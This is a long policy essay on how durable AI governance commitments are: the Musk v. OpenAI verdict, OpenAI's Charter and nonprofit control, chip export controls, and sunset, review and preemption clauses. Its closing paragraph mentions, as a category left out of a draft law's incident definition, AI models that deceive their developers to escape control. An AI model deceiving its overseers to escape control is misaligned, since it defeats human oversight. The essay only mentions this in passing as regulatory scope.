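Musk sued OpenAI in a California court in February 2024 and sued again in federal court that August. He alleged that Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's contributions at $38 million, and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* at about $44 million. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations had no conditions attached, according to The Decoder (2026). They also said that OpenAI had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, a rival it had once set itself apart from by being a nonprofit.

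Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in May 2025 that, under the law on who may act for a charity, Musk could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf, which left him suing for himself. The resulting claim was peculiar, at least as OpenAI (2026) described it in a court filing. Musk's expert estimated how much of the value of the nonprofit's share of the business came from Musk's gifts, and concluded that the nonprofit owed him that amount, over $100 billion.

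Three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his demands, asking for the gains to go to the nonprofit, for Altman's removal from its board, and for the court to unwind the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI answered that in California only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general can seek a director's removal. It also argued that the court would be displacing the two attorneys general, who still supervised the nonprofit. That was a good argument against Musk, but it will make it awkward for OpenAI to dispute the attorneys general's authority later.

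By the end of the three-week trial, the jury had two main claims to consider, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, it unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding the same day. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so nobody decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

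The deadline for suing puts donors in a weak position. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off for the first claim as 5 August 2021, exactly three years before Musk filed in federal court. OpenAI had openly created its capped-profit company two years before that cut-off. A donor who objects must therefore sue soon after the nonprofit promise is first loosened, when the damage is small and hard to prove, while the attorney general can wait to see what follows.

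Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he warned that the result created "a precedent to loot charities". That is an exaggeration, because the finding was about dates, not about what charities may do with their assets. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested Musk might struggle on appeal. Appeal courts seldom overturn a finding of fact. Even if Musk won a new trial, he would still face the limits on what a donor can ask for.

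### The Charter's promise to step aside

OpenAI made a second promise in its Charter, a statement of principles it published in April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

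On 26 April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles that did not include that pledge. In the nearest equivalent, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) noted the omission the next day. By June, OpenAI (2026) was describing its work as guided by the new principles. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that, commercially, "competition drives progress".

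Nobody outside OpenAI was in a position to object, because the promise was not attached to any property and a rival that wanted OpenAI's help would have had no obvious right to sue for it. OpenAI could also have avoided the clause without withdrawing it, by judging that the rival was not "value-aligned" or that OpenAI's own models were just as close to AGI.

The attorneys general have given the Charter more legal standing than it had in 2018. The California memorandum requires the company to publish it, and Delaware's conditions also require the company to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. Jennings could argue that this includes stepping aside. The directors would probably answer that they serve humanity better by staying in the race, and a court would be reluctant to overrule them on that.

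OpenAI also had a contract under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Originally, OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. Willison (2026) traced the clause through OpenAI's announcements since 2019 and found that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026. Only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and they can agree to drop a clause at any time.

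### Whether the nonprofit is really in control

Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. One large counterexample is that the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying it no longer had confidence in him. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the people who could ruin the company by leaving had more power, and nothing in the 2025 terms changes that.

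*OpenAI Report Card*, published by campaigners who oppose the restructuring, marked the first anniversary of the agreement. It is a matter of record that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them are supervising themselves. California required one nonprofit-only director besides the chair of the safety committee, and the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The report card also lists deals between OpenAI and companies in which OpenAI's leaders own stakes, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras.

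Their claim that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is weaker. Gioino (2026) makes a similar point in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The wording comes from the nonprofit's annual tax returns, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 2024 version was cut to a single sentence that doesn't mention safety. But the certificate of incorporation sets the purpose that binds the directors, and Jennings's office still describes the mission as including "safe development and distribution".

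The safety committee's power to halt a release is the most valuable thing the nonprofit kept, but there is little public evidence of how the committee uses it. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the company's safety chief gave the explanation. Critics doubt that a few part-time directors have the staff to second-guess the company. If the directors never stop a release the company wants to make, outsiders will struggle to tell whether they were satisfied with the company's safety work or simply deferred to it.

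Much therefore depends on the attorneys general, who also have other interests. The California memorandum opens with several paragraphs on OpenAI's jobs, offices and tax revenue, and commits the company to keeping its headquarters in the state. These have little to do with protecting humanity's interest in the charity. Still, Bonta reserved all his rights when he agreed not to object, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. A successor who concluded that the directors were putting investors first could take them to court without a new law.

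## How to tell a reversible move from an irreversible one

OpenAI's founders promised to be a nonprofit partly so that they could recruit researchers from Google. Anthropic's promise to pause also helped it to recruit. Two attorneys general stopped OpenAI from giving up the most important part of its promise, while Anthropic dropped its own as soon as its board approved a new policy. Since the motives overlapped, something else must explain the difference. Side by side, the seven cases look like this:

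| Move | Purpose at the time | Who could undo it, and how | Who had come to rely on it | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Show progress on safety while officials worked on rules | Each company, by announcing that it was dropping its own | Hardly anyone, apart from the Frontier Model Forum | Text, and form (the White House used it again in 2026) |
| Company safety frameworks, from 2023 | Reassure governments and the public before laws arrived | Each company can rewrite its own; only legislatures can end the duty to have one | Legislators, regulators and companies' compliance staff | Form: a legal duty in three states |
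| Compute thresholds, 2023 | A stopgap in the United States, a compromise in Europe | At first the president, by revoking an order; now three state legislatures, by new laws. In Europe the Commission, by a delegated act | Developers that have planned around the numbers | Text: 10^26 in three states' laws and 10^25 in the EU's |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Win trust when no law required safeguards | Anthropic's board, by approving a new policy | Some staff and supporters | Form, in other companies' frameworks; some effects, in safeguards still in use |
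| AI safety institutes, 2023 | Lead on AI safety without a bill | A British minister or the US commerce secretary, by closing the office | Staff, AI companies, partner institutes abroad | Effects: two working offices under new names |
| US testing of new models, 2024–26 | Keep hacking tools from attackers until defences improved | The president, by revoking the order and having agencies end their agreements | Approved early customers; developers that have planned for the wait | Still running |
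| OpenAI's nonprofit promise, 2015 | Recruit researchers and stand apart from Google | The nonprofit's board, unless an attorney general persuaded a court to stop it | Donors and, in law, the public the charity serves | Part of the text: the nonprofit's control, without the cap on investors' returns |

Most of these moves had a similar purpose, to look responsible before any binding rules arrived. The results range from a withdrawn pledge to a legal duty in three states, so knowing that a move was tactical is little help in predicting whether it will last.

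A move may last even if somebody could easily end it. A single actor could have ended four of the seven moves without asking anybody else: the White House commitments (one company at a time), the pledge to pause, each of the institutes and the testing arrangement. Only the pledge to pause has ended, and it was also the only one of the four that threatened to become very expensive for the actor who could end it.

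### Six questions

The differences between the cases suggest six questions to ask about a new commitment:

1. Who can undo it alone?
2. What happens if nobody acts?
3. Who has invested in it?
4. Has another body copied it?
5. Can an outsider enforce it?
6. Would its effects remain after repeal?

The number of people who must agree to undo a move is a better guide to how reversible it is than how official the move looks. Biden's executive order was an official presidential act, but his successor cancelled it alone on his first day in office. Changing one number in California's SB 53 would require majorities in both chambers of the legislature and the governor's signature. The European Commission's power to change its own threshold falls somewhere in between.

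Existing law usually stays in place when nobody acts. If California's legislators are too busy to reconsider the threshold, it stays at 10^26. The pledge to pause was different, because doing nothing would have become harder for Anthropic with each generation of models, until it had to stop. Whoever makes a promise like that eventually has to decide whether to keep it, and may drop it.

People with money at stake in a commitment may want to keep it or weaken it. Companies that have built compliance programmes have a reason to want the three state laws to stay alike. OpenAI's investors had put in billions of dollars, but they wanted the nonprofit to have less control. So it helps to know who would gain, as well as who would lose, if the move ended.

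When others copy a commitment, its general form is more likely to survive, but the original is not much harder to withdraw. Several companies and three states imitated Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic still withdrew its main promise. An outsider who can sue protects the original wording better, but only by suing in time. Musk sued too late, and the attorneys general settled for less than OpenAI had promised in 2019.

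An analyst can judge a move's effects by listing what would remain a year later if its author repealed it tomorrow. If the American center for testing AI closed, its former staff would still know how to test models, but most would be working for AI companies.

### Two promises, judged when they were new

These questions are useful only if someone can answer them before the outcome is known. In September 2023, a careful reader could have answered most of them for Anthropic's pledge from the policy. The board could amend the policy on its own after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The pledge would stay in force unless someone changed it, and better models would bring the pause closer. Some of Anthropic's staff cared a great deal about the pledge but could not block a change, while investors had far more money at stake and stood to gain if the company kept scaling. No other body had copied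 the policy yet. No outsider could enforce the pledge, because consumer law would apply only to a secret breach. Some effects would probably remain after repeal, since filters against biological weapons are useful whatever the policy requires.

That reader would have expected the pledge to last until it became burdensome, which is roughly what happened. The later copies changed one answer, because by 2026 Anthropic could no longer withdraw the idea by deleting its own text.

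Answering the same questions about OpenAI in December 2015 would have required some knowledge of charity law, under which the directors could not simply give the nonprofit's assets to a business. If nobody acted, the charity's purpose would continue indefinitely. Hardly anyone had a stake in keeping the nonprofit in control, and the investors who arrived from 2019 wanted it to have less control. None of OpenAI's main rivals put itself under a charity. But the attorneys general could enforce OpenAI's commitment to its charitable purpose.

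Giving up OpenAI's promise of nonprofit control would be hard to reverse. If the nonprofit sold its control, it would have billions of dollars to spend on good causes, but it could hardly buy back control of a company worth hundreds of billions. Anthropic, by contrast, could restore its pledge next week.

Adding up the answers would have been misleading. Anthropic's pledge had defenders inside the company and soon had imitators outside it. OpenAI's promise had few defenders inside the company and no imitators, and part of it survived because two officials had the power to go to court. Somebody in 2015 could have predicted that the state would have a say, but not how much the officials would let OpenAI change.

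### Chip export controls

American officials have repeatedly rewritten the controls on selling AI chips to China, but they may be unable to undo their effects. Most of the seven cases have the opposite pattern.

The Commerce Department introduced the chip export controls in October 2022 to deny China the computing power for advanced AI, especially for military uses. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for Chinese customers, and a year later the department tightened the rules to cover those too. Nvidia then made the H20, which was slow enough to be legal. In April 2025 the department required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

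The diffusion rule never took full effect. The Biden administration issued it in its last week, in January 2025. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system that put countries in tiers, and companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, told its officers not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

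Officials then left the text in the regulations for 18 months. Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity during that time, because parts of the abandoned rule had codified older guidance that companies still needed. BIS removed most of the rule in November 2026 but kept two provisions, one of which applies American controls on foreign-made chips worldwide. It also deleted the rule's category for AI model weights, which contained one of the copies of the 10^26 threshold.

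The decision on the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, was just as quick. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusing a licence with case-by-case review. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait, keep sales to China to at most half of American sales, and have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. The change took effect on 15 January 2026, the day BIS published it. One office reversed a central part of the policy without a vote or a public comment period, which a 2018 law exempts it from holding.

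In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the controls again. It now requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. This rule also took effect on publication, and BIS is collecting comments afterwards.

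The effects have been much harder to reverse. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, has said that the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). He wanted looser controls, so he had a reason to choose a striking number. The research firm IDC estimates that Nvidia had 34 per cent of the market in the first half of 2026 and the Chinese company Huawei had 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in those six months, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks also increased their shipments.

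The best evidence that the effects will last is that few chips seem to have reached China since the US eased its export restrictions. BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but its records list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that very few H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

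Sales later picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200-generation chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

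Even so, China has not caught up with the United States. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Meanwhile, Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its own domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would have about as much as Nvidia but only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. The lasting result is a Chinese industry with a large home market and software written for its chips. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips in April 2026.

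China might have built this industry anyway. Its government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chip production was under way years before the AI boom. Brady Wang, an analyst at the market research firm Counterpoint, thinks China will probably keep pursuing self-sufficiency whether or not Nvidia can sell there.

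These plans explain why Huawei had a chip to sell in 2022, but not why customers bought it. If Huang's figure is roughly right, Chinese companies were still buying nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia eight years after the fund began. But *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* dates the rush to self-sufficiency from 2019, when the United States cut Huawei off from some advanced chips, so the 2022 controls cannot be the whole cause. They probably brought forward a change Beijing wanted, but nobody knows by how many years.

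Someone other than the government that made a move may also be able to reverse its effects. Chinese demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and smugglers keep bringing in Nvidia's. Beijing could let the chips in Hong Kong through tomorrow. Washington can still rewrite its own rules whenever it likes, but it can no longer restore the old market by itself.

Selling AI chips to China and refusing to sell them both have effects that outlast the decision, so refusing now and deciding later does not necessarily preserve option value. Nobody can recall a chip from a Chinese data centre, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. But while Washington refused to sell, Huawei gained customers who might not return to American suppliers.

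### Testing the method

It is easy to write questions that fit seven known outcomes, just as Kumar and Manning could reproduce the years their figures came from. The choice of cases is a bigger problem. A pledge that becomes law leaves a bill number, a lobbying record and lawyers' notes, while a forgotten pledge may leave only a press release. The seven cases include withdrawn promises, but only ones whose withdrawal attracted attention.

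The Seoul commitments give a more balanced picture than SB 53 of whether company pledges become law, because the full list of signatories is public, including the six companies that published no framework in time. Someone who studied only SB 53 might conclude that pledges tend to become law.

To get a fair sample, researchers would have to list every pledge of a certain kind when it was made, such as everything companies and governments promised at the AI summits. One group would answer the six questions then. Years later, a second group that had not seen the answers would check how much of each pledge's text, form and effects remained. The researchers would also need to include pledges that were almost made, because a rule that lasts for 20 years might have come about without the pledge. No one seems to have done such a study of AI pledges.

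Close referendums provide something similar for laws. A measure that wins 50.1 per cent of the vote has almost the same public support as one that gets 49.9 per cent, so luck largely decides which of them passes. If the measures that passed are more often in place decades later, passing probably made the difference. An economist applied this reasoning to more than 800 policies that American states had voted on since 1900, each decided by 2.5 percentage points or less. A hundred years after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had barely passed were in place, against just under 40 per cent of those that had barely failed. The gap was about as large after 20 years.

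The economist found no sign that policies changed people's minds or created their own supporters. People mostly stopped thinking about them once the campaign was over. This fits poorly with Pierson's account, in which a rule lasts because people have invested in it, and it suggests giving extra weight to the question of what happens if nobody acts. Policies that attracted more news coverage or directly affected more people were also less persistent, which suggests that AI policies may not last as long as most.

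Defeated campaigners also try again. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) used the same method to study local votes on conserving land. Places where a measure barely failed later held about half a referendum more, on average, than places where one barely passed. In the larger dataset, too, many measures that had barely failed passed within a few decades, and bills that failed in Congress often came back in a weaker form. Similarly, after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, Wiener returned with SB 53, a weaker bill.

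These findings may not apply to voluntary pledges. A successful referendum usually creates a law that stays in force until somebody repeals it, while a company can stop following a pledge but leave it on its website. The economist also recorded whether a policy was in place, not whether it still had an effect.

Even a fair sample would not prove that a pledge caused a similar law. The evidence of copying is strong for the 10^26 threshold, fairly good for the safety frameworks and weak for the G7 code. Drafters' emails and early versions of a text would help settle the weaker cases, but they would not show what legislators would have done with nothing to copy.

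Motives are even harder to establish, and the evidence for the purposes in the table varies a great deal. OpenAI's are unusually well documented because a lawsuit made emails from 2015 public, though the litigants chose which ones to rely on. For the companies that signed the White House commitments, there is little evidence besides public statements. People who explain themselves later, as the Soviet negotiator Kovalev and Anthropic's Karnofsky did, often have something to defend. Once a promise has failed, people also tend to assume that those who made it never meant it. Because motives are so hard to establish, none of the six questions is about them.

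A better test is to answer the questions now for promises whose outcome is still unknown. One such promise is Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve the next one. The company can drop the wait on its own, no outsider has an obvious way to enforce it, and each wait slows the company in a close race. These answers suggest the wait will not last long unless rivals adopt it or Congress requires it.

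The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the White House pledge of September 2026, should last longer on paper. Any signatory can leave on its own, but leaving would attract criticism, and a company can instead stay and do little to carry out the pledge. If Anthropic is still waiting 14 days at the end of 2028 while its competitors don't, or if several companies have publicly renounced the Joint Commitment, the six questions are a poor guide.

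## How to write commitments that can be changed

Anthropic can drop its 14-day wait at any time, so the wait is easy to correct but nobody can safely rely on it. California can change the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 only by passing another act, so companies can plan around the number for years, even if it turns out to be wrong. Most commitments need to be both correctable and reliable to some degree.

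### What a review is worth

Option value is the result of a subtraction:

option value = expected value of deciding after learning − best expected value of deciding now

Suppose a legislature is considering a safety rule for AI developers. If the rule works, the public gains 10 on net. If it fails, perhaps because companies spend heavily on tests that find nothing, the public loses 6. The two outcomes are equally likely.

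A rule that nobody can change is worth 2 on average, which is better than having no rule. If the legislature adds a review that stops a bad rule early, so that the public loses only 2, the average rises to 4. The option to stop is therefore worth 2.

| | If the rule works | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Rule with a review | 10 | −2 | 4 |
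| Rule with a review, and weaker compliance | 6 | −2 | 2 |

The last row accounts for how companies react. A developer that expects a rule to lapse may hire a few contractors instead of building a permanent security team, so the public gains less even if the rule is good. If the good outcome shrinks from 10 to 7, the review is still worthwhile, with an average of 2.5. At 6 it makes no difference, and below 6 the legislature would do better to make the rule permanent and accept the risk.

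The break-even point also depends on how sure the legislature is that the rule will work. If the chance is 80 per cent, the fixed version is worth 6.8, and including a review is better only if the good outcome is still worth more than 9.

These figures are invented, but real rules involve the same trade-off. A rule that is easy to change is less credible, and this matters most when compliance takes years of investment, as protecting model weights against hostile states does. It matters much less for a duty to publish reports.

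### The argument for waiting

With the same numbers, the legislature could do even better by waiting to pass anything until it knows whether the rule works. It could then pass only a good rule, and the average would be 5.

In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues for delay using the idea of a real option, which in finance is the right to make an investment later without any obligation to do so. Legislators have the same kind of option with a new technology, and they use it up when they pass a law. Rinehart argues that waiting would not leave AI unregulated, because more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on it, and agencies can also use older powers such as product recalls. Delay does leave companies uncertain, which is one reason some of them lobby for federal rules, but Rinehart thinks hasty state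 laws could leave everyone worse off.

Waiting is worth 5 only if the delay does no harm, the legislature can learn what it needs without the rule, and it can still act afterwards. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted the last condition in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change its course fairly easily but don't know what to change. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

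Callander (2025) makes a similar argument about politics in *Regulating AI*, a chapter written for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Policymakers learn what a technology does mostly by letting people use it. But as use grows, the industry gains workers, money and public sympathy, which it can use to resist regulation. Policymakers who wait for the right rule may therefore no longer be able to pass it. Callander cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. The first companies can also lobby for standards that favour their own methods, which gives later companies a reason to copy those methods and leaves the alternatives unexplored.

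If the legislature in the example had an 80 per cent chance of still being able to pass the rule after it had learned more, waiting would be worth 4, the same as passing the rule now with a review. If the chance were below 40 per cent, waiting would be worth less than even the fixed rule.

Callander offers a theory without measurements, and recent events fit it only partly. Lobbying by AI companies helped keep audits out of California's law. The companies had grown larger and richer by 2026, yet Illinois required audits that year, after the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. A frightening event can restore lawmakers' power to act, but they can hardly plan on one, and they may write a worse law in a hurry.

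Rinehart also argues that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. This is a reason to pass at least a reporting law now, because outsiders can't detect a danger inside a company that doesn't have to report it.

### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, argue that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now and use the time to quickly build the knowledge, staff and legal powers to regulate well later.

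Winter and Bullock assume that AI as momentous as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight, and that governments will take years to prepare for that. They call their strategy radical because of how much they would spend on it. They argue that a measure would be worth the money even if it had only a 5 per cent chance of making the transition go better and otherwise achieved nothing.

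They propose that governments:

- require developers to publish their safety plans, report more sensitive information to a federal agency in confidence and, later, submit to audits;
- protect employees who warn officials of serious dangers, even if the company has broken no law;
- set up secure ways for companies, agencies and allied countries to share information;
- let agencies define which models a law covers, so that the definition can change quickly;
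- write the American center for testing AI into law and fund it properly;
- publish security standards for model weights and make federal contracts depend on meeting them;
- hire more experts than today's rules require, and keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies;
- leave state laws in place until Congress has decided what should replace them.

They expect most of this to burden companies very little. For instance, the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months.

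Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047's $100 million cost condition to show why definitions should be flexible. Within months of the bill's passage, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its R1 system. But that run also used far fewer operations than the bill's threshold of 10^26, so SB 1047 would not have covered the model even without the cost condition, and an agency would have had to rethink both numbers.

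Libertarians object that governments usually regulate new technologies badly, citing nuclear power, where heavy regulation arguably deprived the world of a great deal of clean energy. Winter and Bullock reply that almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and that AI with comparable military uses will face regulation sooner or later. An unprepared government is more likely to regulate harshly or incompetently. A related objection is that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) admits that he cannot promise this won't happen, but argues that collecting reports and hiring experts give officials little power to abuse. Other critics would rely on private regulators competing for companies' business. Winter and Bullock like the idea, but note that its best-known versions still need a competent public office to license the regulators.

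Supporters of immediate strict rules say that a small chance of extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that advanced AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, and that authoritarian states would continue their research whatever democracies did. They also doubt that officials can predict a technology well enough to regulate it in advance. For example, Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992 that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They argue that a ban on frontier AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so its supporters should back these measures in the meantime.

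The concern about abuse of power is harder to answer. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers off their list because the Defense Department already seemed to be using such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. But two months later, the Commerce Department used existing export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Leaving new powers off the list would not have prevented this. The episode also supports their claim that unprepared governments improvise.

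The essay is weakest on when to stop preparing and start restricting AI. Winter and Bullock say that a substantive response could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing, but they give no test for either condition. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and it is hard to tell from the essay whether that should count. Legislators could write the trigger into law as an if-then commitment, a type of flexible rule that Winter and Bullock recommend. They would then have to specify sensible triggers years in advance, which was a problem for Anthropic.

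### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause is supposed to make legislators look at a law again. For example, Congress set the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to expire after ten years. The Act protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 September 2025, during a dispute over government funding. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It lapsed again for three days before Congress extended it to the end of September. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reports a third extension, to 11 December.

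Hardly anyone wants the Act to end. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups have asked for a ten-year renewal and that senior Trump administration officials want a straightforward extension. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will not allow a long renewal without limits on how officials may press social media companies to restrict speech. The sunset gives him this leverage because the Act's supporters need his cooperation to keep a law they already have. If the Act had no end date, Paul would have to find a majority for his speech provision.

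The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, whose Cyber Threat Alliance helps companies exchange cyber threat information, has not seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations that had not yet started sharing. This makes sense, because companies that have already set up their systems lose little by continuing, while newcomers hesitate to invest under a law that may lapse.

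The clause has also not led to a better law. Daniel wants Congress to update the Act for AI, for example by covering attempts to copy a model through distillation. He suggests a medium-term renewal to give legislators time to do this. But more than a year after the original expiry, they have agreed only on stopgaps.

One law is weak evidence, and this one had powerful supporters. A law that imposes duties on companies might have fewer. If SB 53 expired every five years unless renewed, a developer that disliked it could end it with enough allies to delay the renewal vote, without needing a majority to repeal it. Sunset clauses are better suited to new government powers, such as a power to block the release of models, because officials then have to justify keeping them.

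### Scheduled reviews

A scheduled review leaves the law in force, so if legislators miss the date, they lose only a chance to improve it. California and New York both require state agencies to report on whether their AI laws need updating (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*). California's first report is not yet due, so nobody knows whether legislators will act on it.

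The European Commission's delay in updating its compute threshold suggests that the power to change a rule is not enough without a set review date. Scheduling a review may not be enough if the reviewer can only report to legislators, who may be too busy to act on the report. In the example, the value of a review falls from 2 to 1 if it stops a bad rule only half the time.

Legislators can strengthen a review by letting its recommendations take effect unless the legislature rejects them. Congress used this method to close military bases after the Cold War. Most members wanted the savings, but none wanted to vote to close a base at home, so an independent commission drew up a list that stood unless Congress rejected it. The same method could help with compute thresholds, where officials also avoid blame by doing nothing.

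### Clauses that accept an equivalent federal rule

The White House commitments of 2023 did not specify who decides when regulation has replaced them. New York's RAISE Act handles this better by letting the state designate a federal rule or standard as equivalent to its own, so that a company following the federal one also satisfies the state. Phillips-Robins and Singer trace the clause to SB 53.

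Suppose a federal agency publishes guidance that asks developers to report serious incidents within three days. Guidance cannot override state law, but New York could accept it, and a developer would then prepare one report for both governments. If the guidance allowed 60 days, New York could refuse to accept it and keep its own 72-hour deadline.

This lets a state avoid duplicate paperwork without giving up its law. It also removes one of the better arguments for preemption, the cost of complying with several sets of rules. The clauses are untried because the federal government has no comparable rules for states to accept. Officials would also have to decide how similar a federal rule must be to count as equivalent, and two states could reach different answers about the same rule.

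### Preemption with an end date

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The sponsors had offered a five-year version by the time the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. A year later, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put a much narrower clause in their draft of the Great American AI Act.

| | Moratorium, 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 |
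|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years, later cut to five | Three years |
| State laws it would block | Most laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models |
| State laws it would spare | Laws that make AI easier to build or use; in the final version, general laws too | General laws, common-law claims, and laws on how people sell or use AI |
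| Federal rules in their place | None | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection |
| Outcome | Removed by the Senate | Still a draft |

Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium because Congress passes so few laws, only 27 in 2023. A broad ban would have been hard to repeal, and Congress would probably not have replaced the state laws. They argue that Congress had previously overridden state laws on a new technology only after choosing a federal approach. The draft Great American AI Act, which appeared after they wrote, fits this pattern because it would override state laws and impose federal duties in the same act.

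Some of those duties go further than any state's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year and every six months after that. The auditor would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, as well as whether it had complied with the law. The draft is weaker in other respects. Unlike California's, its definition of a safety incident leaves out models that deceive their developers to escape control, though it does cover some incidents in which nobody has yet been harmed.

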